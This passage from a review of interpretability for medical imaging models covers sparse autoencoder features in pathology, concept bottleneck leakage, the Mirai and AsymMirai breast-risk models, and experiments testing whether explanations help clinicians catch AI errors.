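A concept vector tests whether a finished model responds to something that doctors already have a name for. To test for fused glands, researchers collect patches that show fused glands and patches that don't, then train a simple classifier to separate their embeddings. The classifier's weights form a direction v, and an embedding that moves along it becomes more like the examples of fused glands. The researchers then calculate how the model's score s changes when a patient's embedding h moves slightly in that direction:

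sensitivity to the concept = Σᵢ vᵢ × ∂s/∂hᵢ

If the result is positive for 90 of 100 slides, a move towards fused glands raises the score for 90% of them. This method, known as TCAV, dates from 2017 and leaves the model unchanged. Its results depend on the examples used. If most of the patches with fused glands came from one hospital, the direction will also reflect that hospital's stain. Researchers can test only the concepts they think of, a limit that audits share.

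### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an embedding z as a longer list h of mostly silent features, do not need a list of concepts in advance. Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026), in *EXPOSE*, turned embeddings of 768 numbers into 3,840 features in this way:

features: h = max(0, W₁(z − b₂) + b₁)

rebuilt embedding: ẑ = W₂h + b₂

loss = Σ (ẑ − z)² + λ Σ h

Training sets the numbers in W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂. The first part of the loss is the reconstruction error, which penalizes discarding information. The second part is a sparsity penalty, which is weighted by λ and grows with the total activity of the features.

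To see why the penalty separates mixed patterns, suppose an embedding has two numbers, and the autoencoder has a direction for each of three features: glands (1, 0), tissue folds (0, 1) and lymphocytes (0.6, 0.8). A patch full of lymphocytes has the embedding (1.2, 1.6). The autoencoder could rebuild it exactly from either 1.2 units of glands and 1.6 of folds, or 2 units of lymphocytes. The penalty is 2.8λ for the mixture and 2λ for lymphocytes alone, so training favours the single feature.

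Many newer versions drop the penalty and keep only the largest features. Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting and directing pathology foundation models*, expanded embeddings of 1,280 numbers into 40,960 features and kept the top 30 for each patch. They trained the autoencoder on more than 120 million patches from 32 types of cancer. The 30 features accounted for just over 80% of the variance in the embeddings, but models that received embeddings rebuilt from them gave almost the same predictions as with the originals.

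### Naming a feature and switching it off

The autoencoder gives each feature a number but not a name. In Kim and colleagues' study, two pathologists looked at the patches that activated a feature most strongly and described what they had in common, such as dense lymphocytes. Because these patches can share several traits, the team also trained a network to turn embeddings back into images. The pathologists watched how an image changed as the researchers increased one feature and held the others fixed. For the lymphocyte feature, more lymphocytes appeared.

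Researchers test whether a model uses a named feature by setting that feature to zero and running the model again. Kim and colleagues did this with a model that detects breast cancer in lymph nodes. They ranked the features by integrated gradients and switched them off in order. Removing only the top five changed over 80% of the model's "tumour" classifications to "normal". The top-ranked feature showed large cancer cells with enlarged nuclei, which a pathologist would look for.

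The same technique can remove a shortcut. The team trained a tumour classifier on data in which tissue folds were associated with normal tissue, then tested it on data in which folds were associated with tumour. Its sensitivity was 0.990 on data like the training set and 0.612 on the reversed set. Switching off five features linked to folds raised sensitivity on the reversed set to 0.950 without retraining. However, the researchers had planted the shortcut themselves and knew which features to look for. Sensitivity alone also doesn't show whether false alarms increased.

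Kim and colleagues then increased the values of ten lymphocyte features in slides from 76 breast cancer patients, and a survival model predicted lower risks. They describe this as a simulated trial of a treatment that gives patients more of their own immune cells, but say it can't replace a real trial. The experiment shows that the model associates lymphocytes with lower risk, but not that adding them would help a patient.

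### How much a few features carry

Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, applied the method to 909,873 CT and MRI images. They compared how well a classifier could recognise anatomy from a model's full embeddings and from only a few sparse features. For BiomedParse, a medical model, the full embeddings gave an AUC of 0.907, and ten features recovered 87.8% of that, or about 0.80. For DINOv3, a general-purpose image model, the full embeddings gave an AUC of 0.912, and ten features recovered 82.4% of that, or about 0.75.

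These percentages overstate how much performance the features recovered, because guessing alone gives an AUC of 0.5. Counting only the part above 0.5, ten features recovered about 73% of BiomedParse's performance and 61% of DINOv3's. In the study's control, sparse features from an untrained network with random weights still reached AUCs of 0.606 to 0.651, or about 70% of BiomedParse's AUC on the original scale.

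A vision-language model, rather than a clinician, described the 100 features from each model that scored best for coherence. A separate run of the same vision-language model then tried to pick the right description for each feature from five options. It succeeded for 83 of the DINOv3 features and 70 of the BiomedParse features, compared with 20 expected by chance. The scans showed normal anatomy, so the study is evidence that sparse features can capture organs and scan types. It did not test the harder question of whether ten of them could describe a tumour.

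### Scanner effects in prostate cancer

Witte and colleagues used sparse features to reduce the scanner effects that audits keep finding in embeddings. They had 8,141 small samples of prostate cancer, each scanned with two set-ups, A and B. They trained a simple classifier on the sparse features to distinguish A scans from B scans, and its weights showed which features it relied on. The team switched off those most characteristic of B, then trained another classifier, on A scans only, to predict relapse within five years. They tested it on both kinds of scan and on four sets of samples with other differences in preparation or scanning.

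| What the relapse classifier received | AUC, scans A and B | AUC, four unseen sets |
|---|---|---|
| Original embeddings | 0.684 | 0.614 |
| All 3,840 sparse features | 0.693 | 0.609 |
| 256 scanner features switched off | 0.696 | 0.610 |
| 3,500 features switched off | 0.692 | 0.622 |

The gains are small. Even with 3,500 features switched off, the AUC was 0.07 lower on the unseen sets than on the familiar scans, and for unusually thin tissue sections it was lower than with the original embeddings (0.586 against 0.605). The best number of features to switch off also differed between the familiar scans and the unseen sets. A developer who had only the familiar scans would have chosen 256, and the model would then have done slightly worse on the unseen sets than with no sparse features.

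Most surprisingly, the classifier predicted relapse about as well from the remaining 340 features as from all 3,840 (last row). Witte and colleagues conclude that scanner and relapse information are partly separate in the sparse features. This fits Zhang's earlier experiment, which removed most of the hospital information from an embedding while losing little else.

### Named features for Gleason grading

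The most useful names for a doctor would be those that pathologists already use to justify a grade. In *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading*, Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis (2026) trained an autoencoder with 2,048 features on prostate biopsies. They then trained it further on 812 tissue samples from Mittmann and colleagues' collection, in which three pathologists had outlined structures such as cribriform glands (sheets of tumour cells with round holes, a form of pattern 4). This step trained some features to match the outlines, and 69 features received one or more of six names. A grading network then took all 2,048 features, named and unnamed, as input.

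The researchers measured how much the grading depended on the named features by switching off those for one pattern and counting how many areas the network still assigned to that pattern. Because removing any features could disrupt the network, they also switched off 20 random sets of unnamed features, each the same size as the named set and with similar activity.

| Pattern | Named features removed | Change, all 506 slides | Change, 100 slides | Change after random removals, same 100 slides |
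|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | −97.6% | −97.8% | −9.5% to +11.1% |
| 4 | 34 | −48.7% | −54.4% | −8.3% to +11.9% |
| 5 | 20 | −89.9% | −88.0% | −14.9% to +31.1% |

This is stronger evidence than a heat map gives, because the researchers altered the features and saw the grade change. When they removed the features for well-formed glands, which indicate pattern 3, the network also assigned 52% more tissue to pattern 4. It seems to have treated tissue without signs of pattern 3 as something worse.

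The network still classified about half of the pattern 4 areas as pattern 4 without any of the features named for that pattern. It therefore relies partly on features that nobody has named. This is partly because the pathologists had outlined too few glomeruloid glands, another form of pattern 4, to match a set of features to them.

### What a name leaves out

A feature can pass the switching-off test and still have the wrong name. The test shows that a model needs the feature, but the name comes from people who looked at examples. Zafeiriou and colleagues checked each feature against the pathologists' outlines in 203 held-out samples. Of the 24 features named for cribriform glands, 20 were more closely tied to cribriform glands than to any other structure. Only one in five of the features named for comedonecrosis, which is dead tissue in the middle of a tumour gland, was tied most closely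 to comedonecrosis. The comedonecrosis features mostly responded to cords of tumour cells too, because the two often occur together.

Kim and colleagues found a similar problem in a model that predicts EGFR mutations in lung cancer. Its two most influential features both looked like "hobnail" cells, which bulge into the space inside a gland. When the researchers increased each feature, they saw that one also covered the tissue around the glands, so "hobnail" describes only part of what it responds to. That feature's activity also correlated with that of several immune genes. A single pattern can also be spread over several features. *SCALE* (2026) describes a way to alter slides by changing a combination of features at once, since one feature may not be enough to represent a structure.

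Vilars and colleagues used gene activity in the same tissue to build a benchmark of 52 cell types, which provides a check that does not depend on visual judgment. For each cell type, they chose the group of features that best matched its marker genes, after subtracting a penalty for groups that also matched other cell types. Without the penalty, the best matches for the 52 cell types came from only 34 to 43 groups, so some groups would have received several names.

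With the penalty, the eight pathology models scored between 0.299 and 0.371, and three models trained on other kinds of image scored between 0.214 and 0.232. Vilars and colleagues infer that pathology models represent cell types better, and every comparison between the two families supports this. But the correlations with individual cell types are often modest, and for mast cells and three other kinds of immune cell the pathology models averaged only 0.02 to 0.04. A classifier trained directly on the gene measurements also correlated more strongly with the cell types than the best group of features did, averaging 0.33 to 0.54 across the models, compared with 0.21 to 0.37 for the features. The embeddings therefore contain information about these cells that no single group of features isolates.

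A more basic objection is that the features themselves may be partly an accident of training. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same language model with the same data, changing only the random starting weights. They matched each feature to its closest counterpart and counted it as shared if their similarity was at least 0.7, where 1 means identical. In Llama 3 8B, only 30% of features were shared between two runs. In a much smaller model the figure was 42%, and across nine runs about 35% of the features appeared in only one. Many of these one-off features made sense to a reader, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

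Paulo and Belrose conclude that a set of sparse features is a useful way to divide up a model's embeddings, but not a list of the features the model "truly" uses. If a hospital's expert found no stain feature in one run's list, another run might still produce one. Features varied less between runs for autoencoders with a sparsity penalty, like that of Witte and colleagues, than for those that keep only the largest features, and they varied more as the number of features grew.

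These were language models, and the medical results are more reassuring about the names given to features. Zafeiriou and colleagues repeated their procedure seven times, including three runs with autoencoders trained from scratch. For five of the six structures, the accuracy of the resulting maps varied by less than 0.01. Comedonecrosis was again the exception, with an AUC that ranged from 0.719 to 0.860. Vilars and colleagues also found that their ranking of models changed little between runs. Individual features may differ from run to run, but a group of features tied to outside evidence, such as pathologists' outlines or gene activity, seems fairly stable.

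### Concept bottleneck models

Instead of searching for names afterwards, developers can build the names into the model. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of concepts from the image, and then predicts the diagnosis from that list alone:

ĉ = g(image), ŷ = f(ĉ)

loss = loss(ŷ, y) + λ Σₖ loss(ĉₖ, cₖ)

Here cₖ is a person's label for concept k, such as whether fused glands are present, and y is the diagnosis. The network that Mittmann and colleagues trained for Gleason grading works much like this. A doctor who disagrees with the value the model gives a concept can correct it and see how the prediction changes. For example, a hypothetical model might compute its score as 3 × fused glands + 2 × solid sheets − 1.5. If it gives fused glands 0.9 and solid sheets 0.1, the score is 1.4, which means an 80% probability of high-grade cancer. A pathologist who sees that the glands only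 look fused because the blade cut them at an angle can set fused glands to 0, and the probability drops to 21%.

A concept's value can, however, carry information unrelated to its name, a problem researchers call leakage. Suppose the model outputs 0.91 for fused glands on slides with one hospital's stain and 0.90 on slides with another's. A doctor would read both as "fused glands, about 90%". But if the final step computes a log-odds score as 400 × (value − 0.905), the two values become risks of 88% and 12%. When developers train both steps together, gradients from the diagnosis also update the concept network, so training favors any such encoding that lowers the loss.

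*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes task leakage, where a predicted concept contains more information about the diagnosis than the true concept does, from leakage between concepts, where a predicted concept contains extra information about another concept. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a test for leakage. Researchers rank the concepts by how strongly their true values are associated with the diagnosis, then try to predict the diagnosis from the least associated ones. The true values of those concepts should predict it poorly. If the model's predicted values do much better, they must contain information beyond the concepts themselves.

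*Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports task leakage for four designs: 0.0523 for a standard bottleneck model, 0.0982 and 0.1084 for two more elaborate versions, and 0.0017 for a fourth. The fourth has almost no measured leakage only because it predicts the diagnosis from the image instead of from its concepts. A buyer comparing only these scores would choose the model whose concepts explain the least. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) found that the amount of leakage depends on the numbers of features and concepts, and that the choice of classifier affects how reliably researchers can measure it. Their evidence comes mainly from artificial data, where the right answer is known.

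Rounding every concept to yes or no would block the code in the example, since 0.90 and 0.91 both become "yes". It would also erase real differences between doubtful and clear glands. Some developers deliberately let the model use the image directly for the diagnosis, alongside the concepts, because relying on the concepts alone can make it much less accurate. A doctor who corrects a concept in such a model may see little change in the diagnosis.

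### Prototype models

Prototype models use examples in place of words. During training, the network selects or learns a set of typical patches p₁, p₂ and so on, and scores a new image by how closely it resembles each:

score = Σₖ wₖ × similarity(image, pₖ)

A doctor can look at the prototypes with the greatest effect and judge whether the resemblance is real. Zafeiriou and colleagues describe ProtoMIL, which builds a slide classifier of this kind from sparse features and lets users intervene on them. According to Witte and colleagues, experts can switch off those that respond to ink or staining artefacts. But a prototype does not show why the network judged two patches similar. A pathologist may see that both contain crowded glands, although the network matched them by their shade of blue. Naming the prototype helps only if someone has tested whether the name is correct.

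### Mirai and AsymMirai

The best-known attempt to make an outcome-trained cancer model readable was made on Mirai, which estimates a woman's risk of breast cancer over the next one to five years. Its developers trained it on mammograms from 56,786 patients and later tested it at seven hospitals on three continents. A convolutional network turns each of the four standard images from a screening visit, two angles of each breast, into a grid of learned features. A transformer then combines the four grids and produces five risks, one for each year. Jon Donnelly, a doctoral student at Duke University, says in RSNA's *Researchers Develop Deep Learning Model to Predict Breast Cancer* (2024) that no one knew how Mirai reached its decisions.

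Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues (2024), in *AsymMirai*, ran Mirai on public collections that had images of only one breast. Mirai needs images of both, so they supplied a mirror image for the missing side, and Mirai predicted low risk for every patient. They then mirrored images from patients who had images of both breasts. Mirai again predicted low risk, even when the image contained a lesion that needed further investigation. It seemed unable to give a high score without a difference between the left and right breasts.

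They built a simpler model around this idea. AsymMirai keeps Mirai's convolutional network and replaces the transformer with a comparison of the two sides. It flips one breast's grid so that matching places line up, subtracts one grid from the other, and looks for the place where they differ most. *VMRA-MaR* (2025), which extends the method to a series of mammograms, writes the central step like this:

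difference at a place = √ Σ_c (left_c − right_c)²

The sum runs over the learned features c. If the breasts differ by 3 on one feature and 4 on another, the difference at that place is 5. At each of the two angles, AsymMirai finds the window with the largest difference, where a window covers 1/25 of the image. It averages the two results into a single score, which it uses for all five years. A box on the mammogram shows the doctor which tissue produced the score.

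The full study covered 210,067 screening mammograms from 81,824 patients in Emory University's breast imaging collection. The team compared AsymMirai with Mirai on a part of the collection that was not used to train AsymMirai.

| Cancer within | Patients | AUC, AsymMirai | AUC, Mirai |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 16,314 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| 2 years | 10,523 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| 3 years | 8,408 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
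| 4 years | 6,807 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| 5 years | 5,419 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

Mirai performed better in every year, although Donnelly and colleagues call the two models' performance similar. Because both models scored the same patients, the team could test the differences directly, and chance was an unlikely explanation (p = 0.002 at one year and below 0.001 after that). The one-year figures are the least informative about risk, since many cancers found in the first year may already have been present.

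The box makes some errors easy to spot. In one woman, AsymMirai predicted a moderate risk because a breast implant was visible in one image and not in its counterpart. In another, it predicted a high risk because staff had positioned a breast badly. A radiologist could discount both scores after a glance at the box. Mirai also overestimated the second woman's risk, placing her higher than 84% of patients, but its output did not show why.

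AsymMirai did much better in patients for whom the box stayed in nearly the same place between visits. Its three-year AUC was 0.92 in 183 such patients. But only 0.9% of the patients with a stable box developed cancer, compared with 2.6% in the whole collection, and the team chose its definition of "stable" after seeing where the AUC rose. By five years the group had shrunk to 59 patients. The finding needs testing in new patients with the definition fixed beforehand.

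### Whether Mirai uses the same criterion

The scores of the two models had a correlation of 0.68 to 0.70, and Donnelly and colleagues conclude that differences between the breasts are a key to how Mirai works. But if Mirai's score were the sum of the left-right difference and an unrelated cue that varied just as much, its correlation with the difference would be 0.71. The observed correlation is therefore consistent with asymmetry accounting for only about half of the variation in Mirai's scores.

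Some agreement between AsymMirai and Mirai was also to be expected. AsymMirai uses Mirai's convolutional network, so both models start from the same learned features, and any two models that predict breast cancer moderately well will tend to agree about patients at very high or very low risk. However, AsymMirai was trained directly on whether patients developed cancer, not on Mirai's scores, according to *Mammo-FM* (2025), which reuses AsymMirai's design with a different network. The *Mammo-FM* version learns partly from Mirai's five-year risk predictions, so its agreement with Mirai would be weaker evidence of a shared criterion.

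The mirror-image test is better evidence than the correlation because it changed Mirai's input. If Mirai had relied mainly on dense tissue, for instance, mirroring a dense breast should have left the risk high. But two perfectly symmetrical breasts are unlike anything in the training data, and a model can give odd results on such images. The test also suggests only that Mirai needs some asymmetry to give a high score; asymmetry alone may not be enough. Donnelly and colleagues accept that Mirai uses other information. Mirai correctly gave the woman with the implant a low risk, so it must have used something that kept an obvious difference between her breasts from raising the score.

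Asymmetry between the breasts appears to be a real sign of risk, whether or not Mirai relies on it. *SideAge-RiskNet* (2026) describes a network that estimates a woman's age from each breast separately. The gap between the two estimates was larger in women who later developed cancer, both in the Emory collection (p = 0.048) and in a second one (p = 0.024). The breast that later developed cancer also tended to receive the higher age estimate, though that result was statistically significant only in the Emory collection.

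Doctors can check where AsymMirai found the largest difference, but not what the difference consists of, because the grids still contain learned features without names. These features also reflect a weakness of the training data, in which fewer than 4% of the images came from African American patients. AsymMirai's three-year AUC was 0.63 for African American women and 0.73 for White women, a gap no narrower than that of Mirai, whose AUCs were 0.69 and 0.77.

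### The cost in accuracy

AsymMirai is noticeably less accurate than Mirai, ranking about 66 of 100 pairs of patients correctly at five years, compared with about 71 for Mirai. Some of the other results also show a loss of performance. Wesp and colleagues' best sparse features recovered only 90% to 93% of the AUC of the full embeddings, even without the limit of ten features. In the bowel cancer study from Graz, replacing the whole risk score with its one recognisable feature also lowered the AUC.

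The results for Gleason grading are different. Mittmann and colleagues' network was slightly more accurate when it based its grades on the pathologists' terms. Zafeiriou and colleagues compared two grading networks that differed only in whether they received sparse features or the original embeddings. At the original hospital, overlap with the reference outlines was 0.728 with sparse features and 0.742 with the original embeddings. On slides from an outside hospital, overlap was higher with sparse features for pattern 4 (0.658 against 0.623) and pattern 5 (0.507 against 0.439). The network with sparse features also agreed better with the grade of the whole biopsy at the original hospital (kappa 0.803 against 0.762).

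However, almost 2,000 of those sparse features had no names. The comparison shows that dividing an embedding into sparse features need not reduce accuracy, but a network limited to the 69 named features would have had less information, particularly about pattern 4. Sparse features also did not solve the scanner problem. In another collection, agreement with two of the pathologists fell from 0.80 and 0.75 on one make of scanner to 0.66 and 0.63 on another, although part of that comparison involved slightly different sets of slides.

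The results are most likely mixed because people can already describe more of the answer for some tasks than for others. Gleason defined his patterns by the shape and arrangement of glands, so a list of these features contains nearly everything a grading model needs. Nobody has a comparable list for predicting whether a healthy-looking breast will develop cancer within five years, so a model restricted to one named sign cannot use anything else in the images that might help. Cynthia Rudin, a senior author on the AsymMirai study, has long argued for building interpretable models instead of explaining opaque ones, but even her team's model lost some accuracy on this task.

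### The cost in discovery

A concept bottleneck can combine known signs in new ways, but it cannot use a sign that is missing from its list. A bowel cancer model restricted to the features in standard pathology reports could not have proposed the tumour-adipose feature. Asymmetry between the breasts, by contrast, was already a known sign. The paper by Donnelly's team cites a 2013 risk model that used it, although Donnelly told RSNA that people had previously used such differences only to detect cancer, not to predict it. The team learned that an opaque model had come to depend on this known sign.

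Naming features after training can reveal unexpected associations. Kim and colleagues believe that no one had linked hobnail cells to EGFR mutations before. In 530 patients with lung cancer, the two hobnail features correlated with the mutation at 0.19 and 0.33. These correlations are weak, accounting for about 4% and 11% of the variation, and the team says that other researchers need to confirm them in new patients. Because the features have a name and not just a number, a pathologist can look for hobnail cells under a microscope and compare them with the result of a genetic test.

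*Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers* (Lazard, Bouzid and colleagues, 2026) automates part of this search. Its method, SCOPE, uses vision-language models trained on pathology to describe what drives a slide classifier, so researchers can form a hypothesis without inspecting the images by hand. Because these models learn their vocabulary from what people have already written about tissue, they may be good at finding an unexpected use for a familiar structure, such as a hobnail cell, but much less good at describing a pattern for which pathologists have no word. Zafeiriou and colleagues kept their unnamed features so that the grading network would not lose evidence that the available labels do not yet cover. They expect to be able to name some of it with outlines from more pathologists.

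## Experiments with clinicians who are shown explanations

A faithful explanation may not help a doctor, who can ignore it, misread it or find it reassuring for the wrong reasons. A useful explanation would make doctors more likely to accept a model's correct outputs and reject its wrong ones. Researchers test this in reader experiments, where clinicians diagnose cases whose correct diagnosis the researchers already know.

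### Accuracy, confidence, trust and reliance

Accuracy is the share of cases the doctor gets right after seeing the model's output. Confidence is how sure the doctor feels about the diagnosis, and trust is how much the doctor believes the model's output. Researchers usually ask doctors to rate both, for instance from 1 to 10. Appropriate reliance means following the model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong.

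Accuracy can improve while reliance becomes less appropriate. Suppose a doctor judges 100 moles with a model that is right about 80 of them:

| Invented example | AI alone | AI with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs the doctor follows, of 80 | 64 | 72 |
| Wrong outputs the doctor follows, of 20 | 10 | 16 |
| Correct diagnoses, of 100 | 74 | 76 |

The explanation adds two correct diagnoses, but only because the doctor follows the model more often, whether it is right or wrong. With explanations, the doctor accepts 80% of the model's errors instead of 50%. If the same model were right about only 60 of 100 moles at another hospital, and the doctor followed it at the same rates, the doctor's accuracy would be 68% without explanations and 62% with them.

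To measure the effect of an explanation, researchers need to compare doctors using an AI that gives explanations with doctors using the same AI without them. A comparison with doctors working alone would also include the effect of the AI's diagnosis. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes an intensive-care experiment in which doctors chose drug doses with no advice, with information from other doctors, with an AI recommendation, or with an AI recommendation and an explanation. Only the difference between the last two conditions measures the effect of the explanation.

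### Melanoma

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) built a network that detects signs dermatologists already use, such as grey patterns or black dots at the edge of a mole. It diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two of them, so it works much like a concept bottleneck model. Its explanation names each sign and outlines where it appears.

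In the experiment, 116 clinicians, nearly all of them dermatologists, each judged 15 images of melanomas and harmless moles. They first worked alone, then saw the network's diagnosis, and finally saw both its diagnosis and its explanation. The rounds were at least two weeks apart. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity.

| | No AI | AI diagnosis | AI diagnosis and explanation |
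|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the AI | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the AI was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |

The AI's diagnosis clearly helped, but the further 0.9-point gain from adding the explanation could be due to chance (p = 0.34). The explanation raised the clinicians' confidence by 12% and their trust by 18%. It also made them agree with the network more often (p = 0.009). The rise in agreement with its errors was not statistically significant (p = 0.126), though the confidence interval ran from a fall of 1.2 points to a rise of 10.9. Since the network classified about 81% of the test images correctly, these figures imply that agreement with its correct outputs rose by only about two points, from roughly 80% to 82%. The experiment therefore gives no sign that the clinicians became better at telling the network's correct outputs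 from its errors.

The clinicians also made little use of a warning in the explanation, which described the evidence for each sign as strong or weaker. Their trust averaged 6.95 out of 10 for predictions made with high certainty and 6.96 for the others. Trust depended much more on whether the clinician agreed with the network's prediction, averaging 7.55 when they did and 4.8 when they did not.

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) reports a better result with 76 dermatologists, who each judged 16 images while the researchers tracked their eye movements. Balanced accuracy was 79.9% when the dermatologists saw only the AI's diagnosis and 82.7% when they also saw an explanation (p = 0.013). On 16 images, that is about one more correct diagnosis for every two dermatologists. With explanations, 34 dermatologists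 did better, 20 did worse and 22 did the same. Among the 25 who wore a dedicated eye-tracking device, accuracy rose from 84.0% to 86.3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

The team suggests several reasons why explanations helped this time. The dermatologists had no extra tasks, such as rating their trust, and they saw only the explanation in which the network was most confident. The network was also more accurate than the earlier one (86.5% against 81%). Practice may also have helped, because in both experiments everyone saw the unexplained diagnoses first and later judged the same images again with explanations. The researchers cite evidence that doctors remember few of the medical images they have seen, but they could have ruled out an effect of order by giving half the dermatologists the explanations first.

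The eye tracker counted fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one point. Dermatologists averaged 14.2 fixations on images where they agreed with the unexplained AI and 19.6 where they disagreed. With explanations, the averages were 16.7 and 22.7. Dermatologists evidently looked more closely when they disagreed with the AI. But on images that the AI got wrong, the researchers found no significant difference between the rounds with and without explanations, so there is no evidence that explanations made dermatologists look harder at its mistakes.

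### Lung lesions and brain scans

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* reports an experiment that gave explained and unexplained AI to separate groups of radiologists, which avoided order effects. Each radiologist examined 50 chest X-rays for lung lesions, which may or may not be cancer. Balanced accuracy was 83.8% with explanations and 79.1% without, a difference of 4.7 percentage points (interval 1.1 to 8.3).

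Both groups detected 90.4% of the diseased cases, so the explanations did not help radiologists find more lesions. The whole gain came from fewer false alarms. Judging by the figures, specificity rose from about 68% to 77%, which would spare some healthy patients further tests. This result is also the best evidence among these experiments that an explanation can help doctors reject errors, at least when the errors are false alarms.

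Heat maps added almost nothing to the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons in an experiment described in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review. The neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans and got 82.5% right alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% with both a prediction and a heat map. The heat map's gain was not statistically significant. In both this experiment and the 2024 melanoma experiment, the AI's answer raised accuracy by five or six percentage points and the explanation raised it by less than one.

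### A deliberately biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) planted a shortcut to see whether an explanation would expose it, which none of the experiments above did. In this study, which was not about cancer, hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused a patient's breathing to fail.

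Jabbour and colleagues gave each clinician nine written cases. Two came without AI, to establish a baseline, and most of the others came with predictions from either a standard AI model or one that the researchers had deliberately biased. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see image-based explanations with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

Clinicians' accuracy was 4.4 percentage points above the baseline when they saw the standard model's predictions with explanations. This figure includes the benefit of the predictions themselves, so it does not measure what the explanations added. The biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and Jabbour and colleagues found that explanations did not significantly reduce this loss.

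The explanations did reveal the bias. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that they highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Sarah Jabbour told The Hospitalist that regulatory guidance had suggested explanations could limit the harm from biased AI. In this experiment they did not. To benefit from a heat map, a clinician has to notice that the highlighted area is irrelevant, infer that the prediction is unreliable, and then disregard it. The clinicians in the experiment were not radiologists, who might have recognised the irrelevant features more easily.

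### Outlines, examples and written reasoning

The form of an explanation can change its effect. In a randomised chest X-ray experiment that also did not concern cancer, 220 American physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each diagnosed eight cases with advice from a simulated AI system. The advice was wrong in two of the eight cases. Half of the experimental conditions used local explanations, which drew a box around the suspicious area, and half used global explanations, which showed a typical X-ray of the suggested disease for comparison.

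| Physicians' accuracy | Box on the X-ray | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| When the AI was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| When the AI was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Physicians did better with boxes than with examples when the AI's advice was correct. When it was wrong, they did badly with both, and the difference between the two could be due to chance. Physicians with boxes also agreed with the AI more quickly, whether it was right or wrong, which the researchers describe as reliance without verification. A box may save time by directing attention to the right place, but it can also make a wrong answer look already checked.

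When the advice was correct, boxes helped radiologists only if the AI reported low confidence, and other physicians only if it reported high confidence. No group saw advice without an explanation, so the experiment compares the two types of explanation but cannot show whether either is better than none.

Written explanations vary in their effects too. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned physicians to four groups for a radiology task. Twenty-four had no AI, 24 saw a language model's standard answer, 30 saw a list of possible diagnoses, and 23 saw step-by-step reasoning. According to HealthManagement's *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, step-by-step reasoning led to the best diagnoses, while the list made physicians more likely to follow wrong suggestions, even though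 doctors routinely use such lists. The groups were small, so the ranking could easily change in a larger experiment. The benefit to physicians also does not show that the step-by-step reasoning reflected how the model reached its answer.

*Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026) reports interviews with radiologists who tried three kinds of explanation for cancer staging on scans that combine CT with a map of metabolic activity. They trusted the kind that resembled clinical reasoning most, although it took more mental effort. A more abstract kind often undermined their trust and lowered their confidence in the system when they detected errors in its overall decision. Another kind let them check individual lesions but did not adequately explain the stage. A developer who chose among the three by trust alone could discard an explanation that helps radiologists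 find errors.

### Wrong advice in pathology

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output without enough scrutiny. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) measured it in cancer pathology. Twenty-eight experts, 25 of them pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with AI. Laboratories need this estimate to know whether a sample contains enough tumour for a genetic test. If the estimate is too high, the test may miss a mutation.

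Because the AI's estimate always came with explanations, including marked cells and example images, the experiment tests how far experts rely on the AI's advice but not whether explanations change that reliance. The AI was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

With the AI's help, the experts' mean error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they had unlimited time, and from 15.3 to 12.2 when they had ten seconds. Rosbach and colleagues then checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, a threshold for one type of DNA sequencing. In 67 of the 560 AI-assisted estimates, an expert crossed that threshold to agree with the AI. These changes corrected 29 wrong judgements but overturned 38 correct ones, so on balance they made decisions about sequencing worse, even though the AI reduced the average error.

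The 38 harmful changes are 7% of the 560 AI-assisted estimates, similar to the 6% to 11% that Rosbach and colleagues cite from other medical fields. The rate must be higher among experts who began with a correct answer and then received wrong advice, because the 560 estimates also include cases where this error could not occur: those in which the AI was right or the expert had already been wrong. However, some experts might have changed a borderline answer on a second attempt without any AI, and no group repeated the task alone to show how often that happens.

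Rosbach and colleagues also measured how far each expert moved towards the AI:

reliance = |final − own| / (|final − own| + |final − AI|)

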